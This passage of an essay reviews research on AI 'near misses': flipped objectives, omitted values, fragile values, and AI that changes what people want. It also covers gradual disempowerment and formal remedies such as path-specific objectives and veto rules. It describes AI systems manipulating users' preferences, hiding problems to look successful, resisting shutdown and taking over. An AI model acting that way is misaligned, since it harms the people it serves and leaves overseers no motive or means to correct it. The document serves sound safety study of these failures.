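In Tomasik's second example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the suffering to be much less concentrated than after a sign flip, because it is a by-product and not the AI's aim. But there could be an enormous number of these minds.

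Generous values could do harm here too. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's has about 3 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. If its designers valued a cow at a tenth of a person, the AI would score almost three times as much by simulating cows as by simulating people. But if the cows were miserable, the designers would count almost three times as much misery as if the AI had simulated miserable people.

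The new minds are harmed, while the people who gave the instruction may be perfectly well. No one will discover the harm unless someone checks how the new minds feel.

### A value that nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a more ordinary error, in which a person cares about L features of the world but can describe only some of them to an AI. The person's utility U rises with every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can increase only if another decreases. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

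Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. With starting values and a floor of zero chosen for illustration, this happens:

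| | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | The system's score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers are pleased at first because the system corrects a real imbalance. After the midpoint, its score keeps rising while total utility falls, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

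Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state under such a system, every feature the system's goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. As long as any well-being remains, the system can take resources from it and use them to increase revenue.

A feature at its floor isn't always a disaster, so a second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. It requires the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u,

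{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

to be compact (bounded, and including its own edges) for every level of utility u. Here C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state s is within the available resources. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. This tends to be true when each further improvement in a feature is worth less or costs more than the last. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete goal and any level u, a low enough floor on a missing feature guarantees that full optimisation leaves the person with no more than u. The particular algorithm makes no difference.

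In this model, U never changes. The recommender's users miss their community as much at the end as they would have at the start, which gives the designers a reason to step in. But if the omitted feature is a person's wish to keep her own values, the first theorem predicts that the AI will sacrifice that wish too whenever doing so frees resources for its goal. This near miss could therefore change what people want, and someone changed in this way may not miss what she lost.

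### A goal that is almost right

The designers of the recommender left out half of what they cared about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that leaving out a single value can ruin the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this argument, known as the fragility of value, in *An even deeper atheism*. An AI that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. If it lacked only our concern for contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that supply pleasant illusions.

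The general argument extends Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees with the right one in every familiar case. An AI limited to familiar options will choose well. A far more powerful AI searches a much larger set of options, and in most of that set nothing keeps the two functions in agreement. The option that scores highest on the wrong function may then score no better on the right one than an option picked at random.

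*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also let people change but steer them towards its own strange preferences, or edit people as humans might edit the parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

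The last two possibilities also change what people want, but for a different reason than in Alice's case. Alice's assistant had no preference about what she should be like. It changed her because a contented user scored well. The AI that edits humanity does have such a preference, and it may not care whether people are satisfied.

#### Does the argument prove too much?

Carlsmith points out that the argument also applies to people, whose values differ from one another's and shift over the years. Some of his friends would accept endless repeated bliss or a life in an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard a future run by them would be worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people could trust only themselves with the future, and only until a book or a love affair slightly changed their values. This is hard to believe, though Carlsmith grants that AIs may differ from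 people much more than people differ from each other.

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that nobody has worked out rigorously when the two functions diverge. The argument also usually assumes a single AI that no rival can check, and it doesn't apply to every kind of value. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, for instance, might be satisfied with many different futures.

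Carlsmith's main reply is that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error than needing one they could trust to optimise the universe. An image classifier can recognise an unusual cat without having quite the human concept of a cat, but it might fail badly if asked to produce the most catlike image possible. Likewise, an AI's concept of honesty might differ slightly from ours in odd cases and still lead it to reject every lie that would matter. Carlsmith accepts that value is fragile when an AI pursues long-term goals without restraint, and he finds the prospect of relying on powerful AIs with alien motives extremely scary. But he has seen no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to follow instructions leads to catastrophe.

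This protects well against an AI taking over, but less well against an AI changing what people want. An assistant could reject every chance to seize power and still persuade Maria to give up her village history for crosswords, then faithfully follow her new instructions.

The two sides agree more than one might expect about how likely such a narrow miss is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every good value except novelty could almost surely have stopped it before it acted. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky writes that current technology is too crude for "that kind of close miss". He expects AIs to get parts of human values roughly right in training and then pursue them in ways nobody intended. If he is right, developers can't yet build the AI that the fragility argument describes, though they can already build an assistant that scores well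 when its users are satisfied.

### Five errors side by side

| | What becomes of people | Who can still object | Does the error show? | How powerful must the AI be? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | They suffer as much as the AI can arrange | Everyone it affects, while they can still speak | Almost at once | Any AI for small harms, an unstoppable one for the worst | Easily in a chatbot, not after a takeover |
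| Wrong idea of happiness | Existing people may be fine, while new minds suffer | The new minds, if anyone listens, and people who check on them | Only if someone checks | Able to create minds | Future suffering only |
| Left-out value | They lose whatever the goal left out | Everyone who misses it | After a period of real improvement | An ordinary recommender is enough | Often, if people still control the goal |
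| Almost-right goal, pursued to the extreme | They die, or live in a world that lacks something vital | Any survivors, but without power | Perhaps only once the AI is very powerful | Far beyond human abilities, with no equal rival | Probably not |
| Changed wants | They live on and may be content | Outsiders, and anyone whose wants changed only partly | Rarely to the person it changed | Perhaps a chatbot for one person, many systems for a society | Possibly, but someone has to want to |

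Of these near misses, people say they are doing best when an AI has changed what they want. They therefore have little reason to complain, and the error can last a long time even in a weak system. If the sign of a chatbot's objective is flipped, users complain and the developer fixes it within days. A flipped sign becomes a lasting disaster only if the AI can prevent the repair. Alice's assistant needed only her trust and several months of conversation, not the ability to prevent a repair. However, no experiment has yet shown a chatbot changing someone's deeper values that thoroughly.

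These failures also differ in how easily they can be fixed, which the last column doesn't show. If a platform has neglected its community's well-being, the developer can change the goal and most users will be glad. But replacing an assistant that has changed someone's values won't restore them, and a second campaign of persuasion to bring them back would raise many of the same objections as the first.

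### Does it remove the judgment that corrects other errors?

The main reason to treat changed wants as a special danger is that people use their wants to judge whether an AI is going wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for incomplete goals provides a test of this claim because it depends entirely on that judgment.

Under the remedy, people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either keep the AI's goal, replace it or switch the AI off. If the AI might do anything at all between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy all diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which takes resources from one feature only to spend them on another. They then define a feature's sensitivity as

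(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or how much value a person gains from feature i for each unit of resources spent on it. If the goal always contains the features with the highest sensitivity, and the AI changes the world slowly enough between checks, every step makes the person better off.

In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a feature with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should ask for more of the first two. When all four features reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers stop. Total utility is then 20, the most the available resources allow.

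Suppose that in the meantime the system has led people to care only a tenth as much about diversity and well-being. They follow the same procedure, honestly and with full information. But when all four quantities are at 5, an increase in revenue or engagement quality seems ten times as worthwhile as an equal increase in diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to continue. They stop it only when revenue and engagement quality have each reached about 7.04 and diversity and well-being have each fallen to about 0.70.

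| | Utility by their original values | Utility by their changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 3.4 |
| Where they would have stopped before the change | 20 | 11 |
| Where they stop after the change | 15.5 | 14.2 |

People have ended up slightly worse off by their original values than if they had never switched the system on, even though every check showed an improvement by their new values. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed U, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to later work. They also warn that the AI must not hinder people's ability to adjust its goal. This system doesn't hinder them, since the off switch works throughout, but nobody wants to press it.

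Other near misses can also end correction. If the AI kills everyone, nobody is left to update its goals, and an AI pursuing −V would presumably stop people from switching it off. Changing what people want is unusual because people keep the means to correct the AI but lose the motive, so someone inspecting the system from outside would find every safeguard in place.

False beliefs can have nearly the same effect. In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime instead of actual crime, or raising reported life satisfaction instead of helping people live well. For a while, people notice the difference and improve the measures. Later, the systems score better by hiding problems and convincing people that things are going well, and people may never all agree that something went wrong. Yet these people still want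 less crime. They would be angry if a journalist showed them the true figures, whereas the recommender's users have seen the true figures and approve of them.

Changing what a person wants also removes only the judgment that depended on those wants. Alice no longer objects to fries, but she would still complain if her assistant lost her tax return. Her sister, who remembers how much Alice once cared about her health, might object on her behalf. To prevent correction in general, an AI would have to change many of a person's values or make her agree to everything, as it does with the yes-man, and do much the same to the people around her.

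### Have contented people lost anything?

If the people an AI has changed are healthy, free and pleased with their lives, one can reasonably say they have lost little. Nobody still has the old wants, so nobody is disappointed that they go unmet. Nearly everyone's values come from accidents of upbringing and company anyway, and most people don't mourn the person they would have been in another century. Carlsmith's friends who would choose an experience machine may go further and say that a satisfying life matters, wherever the satisfaction comes from. A change such as coming to prefer crosswords to local history also seems a mild catastrophe compared with a universe of torment.

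The opposite view is that people's contentment can't settle the matter, because the AI produced it. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgments for theirs takes something from them even if it means well. They write that, at the extreme, people might become "substrates" through which AI lives, which they count as a form of existential risk. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a cosmic tragedy if an AI kept some happy humans in a terrarium and used the rest of the universe for itself, because people could have filled the stars with love and laughter.

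How bad the change is depends largely on which wants have changed. A new preference for crosswords is nothing to grieve over, unless the book was what Maria most wanted to leave behind. The first view is weakest when the lost want protected someone else. If an assistant had instead made Maria indifferent to the lonely neighbour she used to visit, she might be happier, but her neighbour would be unhappy about losing a friend. The same holds for values that protect animals or future generations, who can't complain. The satisfaction of the people an AI has changed is therefore a poor measure of the total harm, even if satisfaction is all that matters.

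### Could more alignment work make near misses likelier?

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, which economists use to argue that a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0 or 100 per cent and the most at some rate in between. If nobody worked on alignment, he suggests, a powerful AI might pursue something unrelated to human values, such as making paperclips. The result would probably be disastrous, but it wouldn't be a near miss because nobody had aimed the AI at human values. Perfect alignment would leave no near misses either. The risk is highest somewhere in the middle, so whether further alignment work increases or reduces it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

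The curve leaves out every other danger, so it doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. Tomasik isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering than the alternatives. A paperclip maximiser would be willing to run simulations full of agony if they helped it make paperclips, while an AI with slightly wrong ideas about happiness might at least avoid torture. He recommends research specifically on preventing near misses, rather than simply more or less alignment work.

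The risk that an AI changes what people want only partly fits the curve. An AI that ignores what people want doesn't score higher by changing those wants, so the risk does begin when developers make human satisfaction part of the objective. But developers can do that without trying to align the AI. A recommender that earns money from clicks can also gain by changing its users, and companies would build such recommenders even if alignment research didn't exist. The left end of the curve is therefore well above zero for this failure.

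#### One in a million

Tomasik also asks whether it is safe to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth. If its sign flips, it creates all the rest. With p for the probability of a flip, the values do more harm than good on average if

p × (1 − 10⁻⁶) > (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶,

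which simplifies to p > 10⁻⁶. A one-in-a-million chance of a flip is enough to cancel the benefit.

No choice of values is safest against every near miss. A flipped sign matters less to someone who wants more of something rare. The universe contains few paperclips compared with the number it could contain, so an AI that set out to destroy them would make little difference. Happiness may be equally rare, which suggests giving the AI only the goal of creating happiness. That protects against a flipped sign but makes the misery of badly built minds more likely, since the AI would be trying to create as many minds as it could.

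Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view of what follows from it. The figure of a millionth is a guess. If the future instead held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the break-even probability would also be a thousandth. He suspects that concern for suffering does good overall among people who can research such questions, but is less sure about building it into an AI. The calculation shows that a very unlikely near miss can cause more expected suffering than a common one, so changed wants could be thousands of times more likely than a flipped sign and still cause less. Someone who cares about more than suffering might still consider changed wants the worse failure.

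### Are human values safer when they drift?

Tomasik thinks people whose values drift at random are less dangerous than a near-miss AI, even if such an AI amounts to human values plus some random noise. Human brains are much alike, and basic instincts probably rule out the worst results. It is hard to imagine most people coming to want as much suffering as possible, but an AI without common sense could acquire that goal through a single error.

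Tomasik thinks human drift can be harmful. For thousands of years, many believers have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture, and such views could become more popular among the powerful. Even well-meant persuasion can backfire. In one of his examples, Anthony persuades Briana to care about animals, but she concludes that most wild animals lead miserable lives and campaigns to reduce their habitats. This horrifies Anthony, who would have preferred that she take up stamp collecting. Still, Tomasik finds it plausible that human values will improve over the next few decades.

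His argument is somewhat reassuring about AI that changes people, because the new values would still have to fit into human minds. Even a very persuasive assistant would struggle to make a whole society want −V. But the comparison depends on drift being random. A system that gains from a change pushes everyone toward it, and small pushes in one direction add up, while random ones partly cancel. Human instincts have also allowed slavery and genocide, so values that fit human minds can still be very bad.

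### Losing influence as well as wants

All the near misses so far begin with an error in an AI's goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and cooperation. If AI takes over the work, these systems will no longer need people, and people will be less able to steer them.

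In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can influence what companies produce by spending money, which most of them have because companies need their labour. Governments also depend on people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. A state funded by oil can ignore them, and one funded by the profits of AI might be able to do the same. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which automated forces might not do.

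No AI has to plan any of this. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect each system's problems to spread to the others. If people who have lost their jobs come to depend on payments from the state, for example, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. The change might look like prosperity for a long time. Even if nobody's standard of living fell, Kulveit and colleagues would consider losing control an enormous loss of human potential.

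When people lose only their influence, they still know what they want but can't get institutions to provide it. Alice could still get whatever she asked for, but she had stopped asking for what she used to want.

Culture connects the two. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems also write, recommend and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology can spread even if its human followers don't thrive. That removes part of the protection Tomasik sees in human nature, because ideas could then evolve partly outside human minds.

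*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) takes this further and calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But they experience a change in their culture as a change in what they want, so they may never feel a loss that would make them resist. On this view, consumer boycotts, public consultations and elections are inadequate protection because they rely on people objecting.

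Sahoo's argument is conceptual, and it overstates how invisible cultural change is. People complain about such change constantly, and older generations often remember exactly what was lost. The argument is also hard to test, since a lack of protest could mean either that AI has captured a culture or that nothing is wrong. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that people will object less to a loss the more their wants have adapted to it.

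People's loss of influence and the change in their wants could reinforce each other. Someone who comes to prefer an AI's company and advice has less reason to defend the jobs, clubs and councils through which people influence each other. As those institutions weaken, fewer people would notice the change in her and have the standing to object. Companies and governments that no longer need her work may also find it cheaper to change her wants than to satisfy them.

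Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could begin long before AI replaces anyone. People will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans on these teams let the AI make their value judgments, and the teams still outperform everyone else, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. The effects could build up in private life too. A woman who takes a job based on an AI's idea of what matters to her then spends her days among colleagues who share that idea, and may not realise how far she has moved from what she cared about.

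Whether people recover could depend on which of the two losses comes first. If they lose their influence first, they know what they are missing, and Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene if they act early. People whose wants change first might hand over their influence willingly and would have no reason to ask for it back.

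## Can it be prevented?

Once an AI has changed what people want, they may never ask for their old wants back, so most proposals try to prevent the change. Nearly all of them do this by changing the AI's objective. Each works only in some cases, usually because it requires knowing what a person would have wanted without the AI, or deciding which of that person's wants to trust.

### Putting the goal out of reach

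Armstrong and colleagues imagine a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If designers tell an AI to maximise the reward that someone put there an hour ago, nothing it does can alter its goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever the note contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues instead propose telling the AI to maximise the reward that someone would have written an hour from now if the designers had never turned it on. The AI can still forge the note, but doing so gives it no information about what a person would have written.

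They show how to repair any learning process in this way. The designers choose a default policy π, and the AI works out which reward function its original learning process ρ would have arrived at under that policy. In each possible world μ, the probability of a reward function R is

Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all histories h.

The AI's real actions don't appear in this sum, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable.

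This is why the repaired agent in the gridworld followed the mother, even in cases where the standard agent asked no one. Its default policy was to walk east three times, which would have taken it to her. If the designers had chosen a walk to the west, the father's answer would have counted instead. The repair prevents the agent from choosing whose answer counts, but the designers still have to make that choice when they set the default policy.

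In the grid, asking the mother doesn't change her answer. Alice's assistant has no such source, because by June its conversations with her have affected anything she might tell it. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection for recommender systems. They argue that counterfactual repairs of this kind assume a person's true preferences don't affect what the system observes next. But a recommender has only clicks to learn from, and clicks depend on those preferences.

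They also consider building a model of the user's preferences in advance and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the real user's preferences. But if the user became interested in politics on his own, the recommender would keep showing him few political articles because the model was out of date.

### Wants as they would have developed anyway

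To avoid holding people to old wants, an AI could use the wants they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this target the natural shifts reward. At each step, it averages the ratings of every version of the person, weighted by how likely that version would be at that time if the AI did nothing:

Σ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over all θ and all steps.

With this target, the AI leaves old Bob alone, because without the AI he would never have believed the conspiracy theories. This also avoids most of the lock-in that occurs when an AI follows his starting wants. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his old self after one step without a push, so converted Bob's ratings count only for the first step. The AI pushes him once and then stops, whereas an AI that followed his starting wants would push him forever.

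This target fails with Derek, who wants to be a poet but hates being one. If the AI did nothing, he would keep his ambition, so the target uses the ambitious Derek's ratings throughout and the AI keeps him writing. A recommender with this target would also keep showing clickbait, because it would rate each headline as a trusting reader would, even after she had stopped trusting them. And since the standard is the values people would develop on their own, the AI gets no credit for helping them develop better ones.

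The calculation also requires knowing how people would have developed otherwise. While few people have AI assistants, a developer can make a rough estimate by observing similar people who don't have one. When almost everyone has an assistant, even the right comparison is unclear. Suppose that all the retired people in Maria's village have assistants that recommend crosswords. If someone switched off only Maria's assistant, she would still take up crosswords, because her friends have. Compared with a world in which only that one assistant is missing, each assistant has changed nothing, although together they have changed the whole village.

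Comparing what people want with what they would have wanted in a world without AI would reveal AI's influence, but nobody can observe that world, so researchers would have to guess what it would be like. After twenty years, its schools, jobs and friendships would differ from ours, and small errors in the early guesses would lead to large ones later. For someone who grew up with AI, researchers could not start from what that person wanted before using it.

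In Carroll and colleagues' simulations of recommender systems, the ideal baseline is a user who has access to everything available and can take it all in. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations. These recommendations aren't chosen for any purpose, but they still influence the user.

### Taking away the gain

An AI that looks only one step ahead can't plan to benefit later from a change in someone's wants. Under what Carroll and colleagues call the myopic reward, it picks whichever action the person rates highest now. It therefore leaves old Bob alone, but keeps pushing him if he is already a conspiracy theorist. It also encourages Derek, who likes the idea until he tries it. A one-step horizon still allows clickbait, and it rules out long-term teaching. Krueger and colleagues also showed that training agents on immediate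 reward doesn't guarantee that they will look only one step ahead.

#### Ignoring one route to the reward

A more selective method lets the AI plan ahead but gives it no credit for what it achieves by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with the parts of the world it calls delicate, which might include a person's political beliefs. It is hard to say what state these parts should be in, and an AI that deliberately tried to change them could easily do harm.

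The method scores an action by calculating what would follow from it if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. In symbols, the AI maximises U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a), where a is the action it is considering, ā is the default action, and Z is the delicate part. Alice's assistant would thus rate months of fast food as if she still cared about her health. It would get no credit for having made her content with them by soothing her.

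Farquhar and colleagues first tested an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and scored each action as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing now earns nothing, because the short way still counts as blocked, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

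This flexibility has a drawback. In one version, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. Likewise, an assistant that changed Alice's wants by accident would have no reason to change them back, and would serve the new ones.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. They used three estimates of how interests would have developed: one kept them fixed, one simulated random recommendations, and one assumed that each reader's preference for their favourite topic gradually grew stronger. All three slowed the drift in interests without noticeably reducing the recommenders' accuracy, and each added at most 15 per cent to training time.

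Interests still drifted because readers in this simulation always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests. A recommender that predicts well shows people their favourite topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, even when it isn't rewarded for the change.

The same experiment tested a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had suggested, which is to keep moving recommenders between groups of users so that they don't benefit from the changes they cause. This slowed learning and at first reduced the drift, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger.

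Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that ordinary, undirected behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. A single bad case can show that people's values aren't stable, but proving that they are is hard.

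Another obstacle is measuring how much of an assistant's success came from changing Alice. A researcher would have to observe how the assistant's advice affects a version of her whom that advice hadn't changed. Experiments can't provide this information without further assumptions, except for effects that take a single step. A simulation can, because its designers can run the same person twice.

#### Charging for the change

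Carroll and colleagues tried a penalty instead. They had already scored recommenders by three sets of user preferences, and they then rewarded a recommender equally for all three scores. It earned the most reward by showing things that users would value under all three sets.

| Long-horizon recommender | By preferences at the time | By preferences at the start | By preferences after random recommendations | Total |
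|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Penalty, trained on a learned model of users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The result in the last row is the most encouraging for practical use. No company knows exactly how its users' preferences change, so the researchers trained a model on records of past interactions, then trained the recommender on that model. This recommender did almost as well as the one trained directly on the simulated users.

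The learned model was less reliable as a warning. It predicted that the unpenalised recommender would score 2.05 by the preferences users would have had after random recommendations, but the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, so a developer could have used it to choose the safer one. But the developer would have underestimated how badly the other served people by those preferences.

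Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that sells advertising might not accept that. Carroll and colleagues also note that the penalty discourages every shift that the designers haven't listed as safe, including good ones. And because the penalty discourages shifts without ruling them out, an AI will still change someone if it can gain enough by doing so.

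### Limiting the influence itself

To rule this out, designers could forbid the change outright. Carroll and colleagues call this the constrained real-time reward. The AI maximises people's ratings at each moment, but may use only policies under which their cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without it:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

This protects Derek as well as Bob. The AI can still do anything that doesn't affect people's minds, such as finding a cheaper supplier for the groceries Alice already buys.

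In Bob's case, though, the AI can only push him or do nothing, and a push always changes who he is at the next step. The constraint therefore forbids every push except one at the very last step, which it allows only because nobody checks Bob afterwards. Old Bob would rate that push at −100, so the AI's best remaining policy is to do nothing, as it is in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Under the same constraint, a personal trainer could never encourage Diana, who is tired now but would be glad of the exercise later.

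The constraint is even stricter for a real assistant, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods. Telling Alice that her train is cancelled changes her cognitive state, so a strict reading would forbid an assistant from telling people anything they wouldn't otherwise have learned.

#### An allowance for influence

*Constructive Alignment* loosens the constraint by setting a budget, B, for how much the AI can change a person's preferences. At each step, it measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances can't exceed B, and no single distance can exceed a set maximum.

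Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 on a ten-point scale and would stay there without the assistant. Suppose also that the budget is 12. If the assistant lowers her concern to 7, it uses 1 point of the budget each week, so it has to let her recover within twelve weeks. If it lowers her concern to 6, it has six weeks. Lasting changes therefore use more of the budget than temporary ones, which is appropriate in Alice's case. But a teacher who gave a student a lifelong love of history would also exceed any fixed budget.

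The formula also has gaps. The paper describes the maximum as a limit on how fast preferences can shift, but the maximum only limits how far they can be from the baseline, so an AI could shift them by the full amount in one step. And because the formula compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to push someone to the political left or right might be measured as having no influence.

*Constructive Alignment* concedes a deeper problem with baselines that assume no intervention. If someone's existing wants involve addiction, violence or discrimination, leaving those wants alone may do more harm than influencing them.

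The paper's rule on beliefs is in some ways more useful. It forbids an AI to increase the factual errors that a person's preferences depend on. This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which look identical from their ratings alone. Bob has to believe false theories to be converted, but an AI can encourage Diana to exercise without misleading her. The rule doesn't protect Alice if her assistant soothes her without telling her anything untrue. The paper also deliberately excludes moral disagreements from the rule.

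### Choosing whose judgment counts

All these methods use a baseline so that the designer doesn't have to decide which wants are better. A designer who is willing to decide can choose one reward function, R_θ*, and apply it at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward. The AI leaves Bob alone if the designer privileges his ratings from before his conversion, and pushes him to convert if the designer privileges his ratings from after it. The method works well when nearly everyone agrees on the choice, such as when a patient trying to quit smoking asks for help resisting his cravings.

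The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had grown closer to being the people they wished to be. It would act where these improved wishes agreed. This would help with Bob, since a better-informed Bob presumably wouldn't believe the conspiracy theories. It might also support some changes that people resist at first, such as piano practice.

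But nobody can ask the improved Bob anything, so the AI has to predict what he would want. If the prediction is wrong, the AI may argue people into the wrong ideal, as Maria's assistant did when it talked her into giving up her book for charity work. There may also be no single answer to predict, because the order in which Bob met new arguments could affect what he ended up wanting. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function. Even the right choice of R_θ* can lead an AI to destroy the wants it serves, as happened to Derek's ambition.

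#### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between the versions of a person by requiring all of them to agree. For each version θ, let

EU_θ(π) = the expected total of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps under policy π.

A policy is **unambiguously desirable** if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could come to have,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. In words, no version of the person may think the AI's policy worse than having no AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI has to choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

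For Bob, suppose the AI pushes k times in three steps. The totals are:

old Bob: 10(3 − k) − 100k = 30 − 110k

converted Bob: 100k − 100(3 − k) = 200k − 300.

If the AI does nothing, k is 0 and the totals are 30 and −300. Each push raises converted Bob's total by 200 but lowers old Bob's by 110. Old Bob therefore vetoes every push, so doing nothing is the only option allowed.

The rule is more useful if the AI has something else to offer. Suppose it could show Bob a football match, which old Bob rates at 15 and converted Bob at −50. Both prefer this to nothing, which old Bob rates at 10 and converted Bob at −100. The rule allows the match, even if it changes Bob's interests a little, because every version of him prefers it to nothing.

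The veto isn't neutral, because it always favours doing nothing when a person's selves disagree. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist today, he gets none of what he wants because a past or possible self would object. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but suggest that if no action is good for every version of a person, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

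Yet the rule isn't always cautious enough. It allows an assistant to frighten Charlie about dehydration until he drinks two units of water a day instead of one, because every version of Charlie, calm or anxious, would rather drink two. The rule is based on each version's preferences between the two outcomes and doesn't account for whether it is worse to be the anxious Charlie. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

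The five targets recommend the following:

| Target | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as they would have developed | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| No change in how wants develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| One step at a time | Leave him alone, unless he is already converted | Encourage him | Leave her alone, unless she already has energy |
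| One privileged version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Every version must agree | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

The two targets that protect both Bob and Derek do so by leaving everyone alone, including Diana.

### Preserving the power to choose

An AI could avoid choosing which wants to serve by supporting people's ability to get whatever they might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals and combines this measure across people. The AI doesn't have to learn anyone's actual goals, which, according to the paper, can change and are impossible to identify with certainty.

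Under such an objective, Alice's assistant would gain nothing by making her easier to satisfy, because her satisfaction isn't part of the score. It would score higher by making sure she could get a salad, a burger or a doctor's appointment whenever she chose.

Many researchers measure this kind of power as empowerment, which is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. If Alice is equally likely to choose any of four meals and always gets the one she chose, her choice carries two bits of information. If a burger arrives whatever she orders, it carries none. In symbols, her empowerment in situation s over H steps is

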